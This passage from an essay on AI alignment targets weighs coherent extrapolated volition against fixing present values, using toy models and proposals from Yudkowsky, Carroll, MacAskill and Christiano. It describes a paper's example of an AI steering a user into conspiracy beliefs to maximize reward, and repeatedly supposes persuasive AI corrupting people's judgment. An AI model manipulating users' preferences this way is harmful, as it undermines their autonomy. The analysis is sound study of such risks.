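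CEV could also replace itself. The first version would determine what procedure people's idealized selves would prefer, and then adopt it. The designers would therefore only need to get the first version roughly right, provided they avoided irreversible steps. Yudkowsky's example of such a step is giving each person an AI that serves only that person's idealized wishes. A collective procedure could later switch to this arrangement, but the arrangement would give people no way to decide together to switch back.

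Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, argues that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on how an AI should find it. Two physicists who disagree about an electron's mass would each object to an AI programmed with the other's estimate, but both could accept one that worked out the mass from experiments. Similarly, people could agree on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) now and set up checks to make sure that whoever later builds the AI implements it.

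Arbital also warns that CEV is much too difficult to attempt with the first advanced AI. An AI that could run it would therefore probably arrive after highly persuasive AI, and CEV starts from the people alive at the time. Better information might correct false beliefs that persuasive AI had given them, but if the AI had changed what kind of people they hoped to become, CEV would build on the corrupted hopes. One remedy would be to start from records of people's minds made before the damage. But Arbital argues for including only living people, partly because everyone in the current political process can accept that simple boundary. Adding people from the past would reopen the argument about who counts.

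Checking the result is difficult too. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV system, look at the future it would bring about, and cancel it because nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse to look, they may miss a technical fault that destroys them. Yudkowsky considered appointing one broad-minded person, the Last Judge, to look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he was sure that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today, as interracial marriage would have horrified most American abolitionists in 1800. The judge could therefore reject a good future because it had corrected one of today's mistakes.

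### An AI held to old preferences

A simpler plan is to record what someone wants today and have their AI serve those preferences from then on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this plan can fail, even though the AI would seem to gain nothing by changing the person, whose new preferences wouldn't count.

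They represent a person's preferences at step *t* by a reward function *R*ₜ, a rule that scores whatever happens. An AI could then try to maximize either of two totals:

by initial preferences: *R*₀(step 0) + *R*₀(step 1) + *R*₀(step 2) + …

by preferences at each moment: *R*₀(step 0) + *R*₁(step 1) + *R*₂(step 2) + …

In the paper's main example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he already believed them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. Over more than two steps, an AI that scores each step by his preferences at the time gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that scores every step by his initial preferences does not show him the theories, as a supporter of early commitment would hope.

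But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the AI regularly might not help, because Bob would keep asking for conspiracy theories. Fixing present values has the same danger if AI has already corrupted them.

Holding an AI to old preferences may not stop it from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to pursue it. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps him writing because it still serves his old ambition.

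These cases are tiny and invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find that each either can lead to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Six of these goals correspond to choices that a society fixing its values would also face.

| Preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
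|---|---|
| Those the person starts with | It holds them to past mistakes or makes them miserable |
| Those they have at each moment | It makes them easier to please |
| Those they end up with | It ignores how they felt about being changed |
| Those they would have had without AI | It gives up on helping them improve further |
| One set that somebody has judged correct, as in CEV | Somebody has to make that judgment |
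| All the preferences they might come to have | Often it can do nothing without making things worse by one of them |

If a society fixes a procedure that accepts what later people say they want, persuasive AI can influence the result by influencing those people. If the procedure ignores what they say, it keeps whatever errors its designers made. The procedure could accept only changes of mind that came about legitimately, but somebody would have to decide which ones did, and if later people decided, AI could influence that decision too.

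CEV avoids relying on later people's stated opinions by predicting what they would think under better conditions. But its designers still choose the starting point, and Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. This didn't much trouble him as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. The designers' choice matters more to anyone who hopes a procedure will let them avoid making moral choices on behalf of later generations.

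### When fixing values does better

A simple model can show how large the risk of corruption must be before fixing values is the better choice. It scores outcomes on a scale where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is as bad as having no future.

- *N* is the value of fixing present values now.
- *V* is the value of waiting if people's judgment stays sound.
- *C* is the value of waiting if AI corrupts their judgment and they never recover.
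- *p* is the chance that AI corrupts their judgment.
- *r* is the chance that they then recover, in which case they still get *V*.

Lasting corruption has a probability of *p*(1 − *r*), and it costs *V* − *C*. Waiting is therefore worth

*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)(*V* − *C*)

As long as *V* is greater than *C*, fixing values now does better only if

*p*(1 − *r*) > (*V* − *N*) / (*V* − *C*)

Suppose *N* = 0.5, *V* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.6, so fixing values now is better than waiting only if the chance of lasting corruption is above 50%. If recovery is impossible, a corruption risk of about 3.4% a year would bring that chance to 50% in 20 years. If corrupted people have a 50% chance of recovering, the chance of lasting corruption can't exceed 50% even if corruption is certain, so fixing values now can never be better than waiting.

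These numbers are only illustrations, and changing them makes a large difference.

| Assumptions | Chance of lasting corruption needed | Yearly risk over 20 years, if nobody recovers | Chance of corruption needed if half recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 0.5, *V* = 0.8, *C* = 0.2 | 50% | 3.4% | Impossible |
| Present values are better (*N* = 0.7) | 17% | 0.9% | 33% |
| Present values are worse (*N* = 0.3) | 83% | 8.6% | Impossible |
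| Waiting achieves more (*V* = 0.95) | 60% | 4.5% | Impossible |
| Corruption is milder (*C* = 0.4) | 75% | 6.7% | Impossible |
| Corruption is worse than having no future (*C* = −1) | 17% | 0.9% | 33% |

The threshold depends only on where *N* lies between *V* and *C*. Even a small risk of corruption justifies fixing values now if present values are nearly as good as any that people would reach by waiting, or if corruption would be far worse than any present mistake. But if corrupted values would be no worse than present ones, fixing values now is never better than waiting, however likely corruption is.

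People's moral views will affect the numbers they choose. A moral realist who thinks present values contain serious errors will put *V* well above *N*. An anti-realist who judges outcomes by present values may see little to gain from waiting and put *N* close to *V*. The experiments on AI persuasion do not settle this disagreement because they measure how far people's opinions move rather than how good their present values are.

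Christiano guesses that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about a fifth, which would make waiting worth about 0.8. Dai guesses that the reduction would be more than half, which would make waiting worth less than 0.5. If *N* = 0.5, fixing values now would be better than waiting by Dai's estimate. But Dai counts locking in mistaken views among the losses, and so would probably give *N* a lower value too.

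### Committing later

The model compares fixing values today with never fixing them, but people could also deliberate for a few years and then commit. Suppose that deliberation steadily raises the value of committing from 0.5 today to 0.8 after 20 years, and that nobody recovers from corruption. If the risk of corruption is 3.4% a year, fixing values now and deliberating for the full 20 years are equally good, at 0.50. Committing after nine years is slightly better, at about 0.52.

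With these figures, people should commit immediately only if the risk is above about 4.8% a year, or 62% over 20 years. Below that level, the benefit of another year of thought outweighs the added risk. Fixing values now is therefore harder to justify than fixing them at some point.

Another assumption of the model is that a commitment would hold. Before AGI, people would have to rely on laws and customs, which a corrupted majority could overturn. If people with sound judgment respect the commitment, corrupted people overturn it, and nobody recovers, then committing is worth (1 − *p*)*N* + *pC* and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*V* + *pC*. Waiting is better whenever *V* is greater than *N*, unless corruption is certain. Such a commitment would hold only when people's judgment was sound, so it would stop them from improving their values when it was safe to do so.

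### Whose values to fix

A single value for *N* also hides disagreement. Most people would score a future built on their own values well above one built on their opponents', so they might all agree to fix values now but fight over which ones. Later generations would have no say, and might reasonably see the commitment as an attempt to manipulate them.

Giving everyone equal weight does not avoid the fight over whose values count. In a comment on Arbital's page, one reader imagines several people who each propose a different rule. Alice would count every living person equally, while Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include people not yet born. Equal weighting is also a poor way to prevent conflict if it takes power from people who can resist.

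Yudkowsky suggested testing such proposals by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda members who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then trying to follow that advice himself. They might accept advice to consider what they would want if they knew more, and to include the rest of humanity, but they would never agree to study his own moral views. "Fix your present values now" fails this test because few people would want al-Qaeda to follow it.

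Waiting might not produce agreement either. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* summarizes MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's argument that people are unlikely to converge on the same values even after long reflection. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, but they may disagree much more once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. MacAskill compares this to two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions and are far apart after 100 miles. He thinks divergence is especially likely if moral anti-realism is true.

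This is a reason to set *V* lower, which helps the case for fixing values now. But MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in compromise. For example, people who want to preserve nature could keep the Earth, while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Nobody would have to decide whose values were right, and fixing a single set of values for everyone could rule out such a bargain.

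### Haste and urgency

People who settle their values in a hurry will make mistakes they would have caught with more time. If haste lowers *N* from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. Even widely shared values can be hard to state well at short notice. Arbital gives the example of supporters of "liberal democratic values", who might want to adjust their definition after more discussion and might not want to be stuck with their first attempt a million years later.

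Urgency is also a familiar way to manipulate people. A salesperson who says an offer ends tonight wants the customer to sign before comparing prices or talking to a friend. The argument for early commitment puts similar pressure on people, and it is hard to check because they would not notice the predicted damage. If they feel their judgment is fine, a supporter can reply that corrupted people would feel the same.

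The argument would be especially useful to someone with persuasive AI. In the experiments on political persuasion, the effect of a single conversation mostly faded within months. A manipulator whose influence fades this quickly has a strong reason to get people to make a binding commitment while it lasts. The argument could also appeal to people with almost any values, since it implies that their current beliefs are worth protecting. By the test that Carlsmith discussed with Shulman, this broad appeal is a reason to be suspicious when someone uses the argument to promote a particular set of values.

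An emergency can be real even though manipulators fake them. Some opportunities do disappear, and it helps if everyone can see why. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Moorhouse, 2026) gives the example of a homeowner who can buy insurance against lightning only before it strikes. The homeowner and the insurer both understand the reason. Moorhouse's example of a deal between the United States and China has a deadline for the same reason. The deadline for fixing values is much harder to verify, because it depends on hidden damage to the judgment of the people deciding.

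A cooling-off period is a sensible defense. European Union law generally gives consumers 14 days to cancel a purchase made online or from a doorstep seller. A society making a permanent moral commitment could take at least a year to confirm it. In the example where deliberation steadily improves the result, a year's delay at a risk of 3.4% lowers the result by about 0.01 through added risk, but the extra year of thought raises it by 0.015.

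### Partial commitment

People can protect themselves against corruption without fixing all their values. A short list of prohibitions would limit the harm corrupted values could do, raising *C*. Limits on binding commitments would make recovery more likely, raising *r*. The table compares these measures when the chance of corruption is 60% and nobody recovers without help. It assumes that the short list raises *C* to 0.4 but lowers *V* slightly, to 0.78, because one of its rules may be a mistake. It also assumes that the limits give corrupted people a 50% chance of recovering.

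| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Wait with no protection | 0.44 |
| Fix values now | 0.50 |
| Wait, with a short list of prohibitions | 0.55 |
| Wait, with limits that allow recovery | 0.62 |
| Wait, with both | 0.67 |

At this level of risk, fixing values is better than waiting with no protection, but every form of protected waiting is better than fixing values. The limits might prevent some valuable commitments and so lower *V*, but waiting with them would still be better than fixing values unless *V* fell from 0.8 to about 0.63. This advantage depends on the protections working, and a corrupted society might remove them. If they failed completely, the value of waiting would be 0.44, the same as with no protection.

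The short list would be safest if it contained mainly prohibitions, because a mistaken goal can shape everything a society does, while a mistaken ban rules out one kind of future. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be readier to prevent things than to bring them about. But a ban can still do great harm if it protects an injustice from reform.

Commitments could also begin weak and grow stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that is at first expected to last only a few decades and becomes more stable as its members grow more confident in their values over hundreds of years. This avoids a hasty decision, but confidence is a poor guide if persuasive AI is influencing the members, because manipulation can also make people more confident. They would need some other reason to strengthen the commitment, such as agreement among groups that had used different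 AI systems or none.

In a reply to Moorhouse's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested leaving even more open by agreeing on general principles instead of the specific terms of a deal, and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would work well if later people really were wiser, but people corrupted by AI could read almost anything into a general principle. The suggestion therefore suits agreements about sharing resources better than protection against corrupted values.

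### Shielding deliberation from competition

Christiano's plan would let people postpone most moral decisions while protecting their ability to make them well. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, and to hand decisions to AI before they trust its judgment. A pause would stop the competition, but all sides would have to give up economic as well as military advantages. Christiano would let the competition continue, with AI systems competing on people's behalf. Once people had worked out what they wanted, they could tell their AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gained.

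In the model, this plan would reduce *p*. If it cut the chance of corruption from 60% to 30%, waiting would be worth 0.62. That is the same value as with limits that let half of corrupted people recover, because *p* and *r* affect the value only through the product *p*(1 − *r*). People would not need to agree on any values beforehand. Christiano pictures them living recognizably human lives, changing their norms gradually, and making even welcome changes to their own nature slowly and carefully.

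The plan depends on AI systems that reliably serve their owners. Its weakest point is persuasion. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but each has a reason to mislead the others. Christiano did not think AI alignment would solve this problem and wished he had a better answer. Some people, such as those with plenty of money to spend on advertising, would also resist the plan because they benefit from the present arrangement.

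The plan would also remove some benefits of competition. Christiano imagines Alice, who never thinks about how to use her resources, and Charlie, who is so careless that he will eventually build a dangerous AI or lose his mind. Today both would probably lose influence to more careful people, but the plan would let them keep it and give Charlie much longer to make a fatal mistake. Christiano suggests keeping some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live, or restricting people's choices until they have shown fairly high competence.

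Even this plan requires an early commitment. If Alice and Bob deliberate slowly while their AIs compete, one of them may pull far ahead before they agree on anything, and they would then lose the chance of a fair deal, as in Moorhouse's example. Since they might not have time to negotiate a full agreement, Christiano suggests a minimal one, in which both avoid learning the result of the competition until they have worked out something better. This would commit them to a fair process for dividing power but leave each free to change their mind about what to do with their share.
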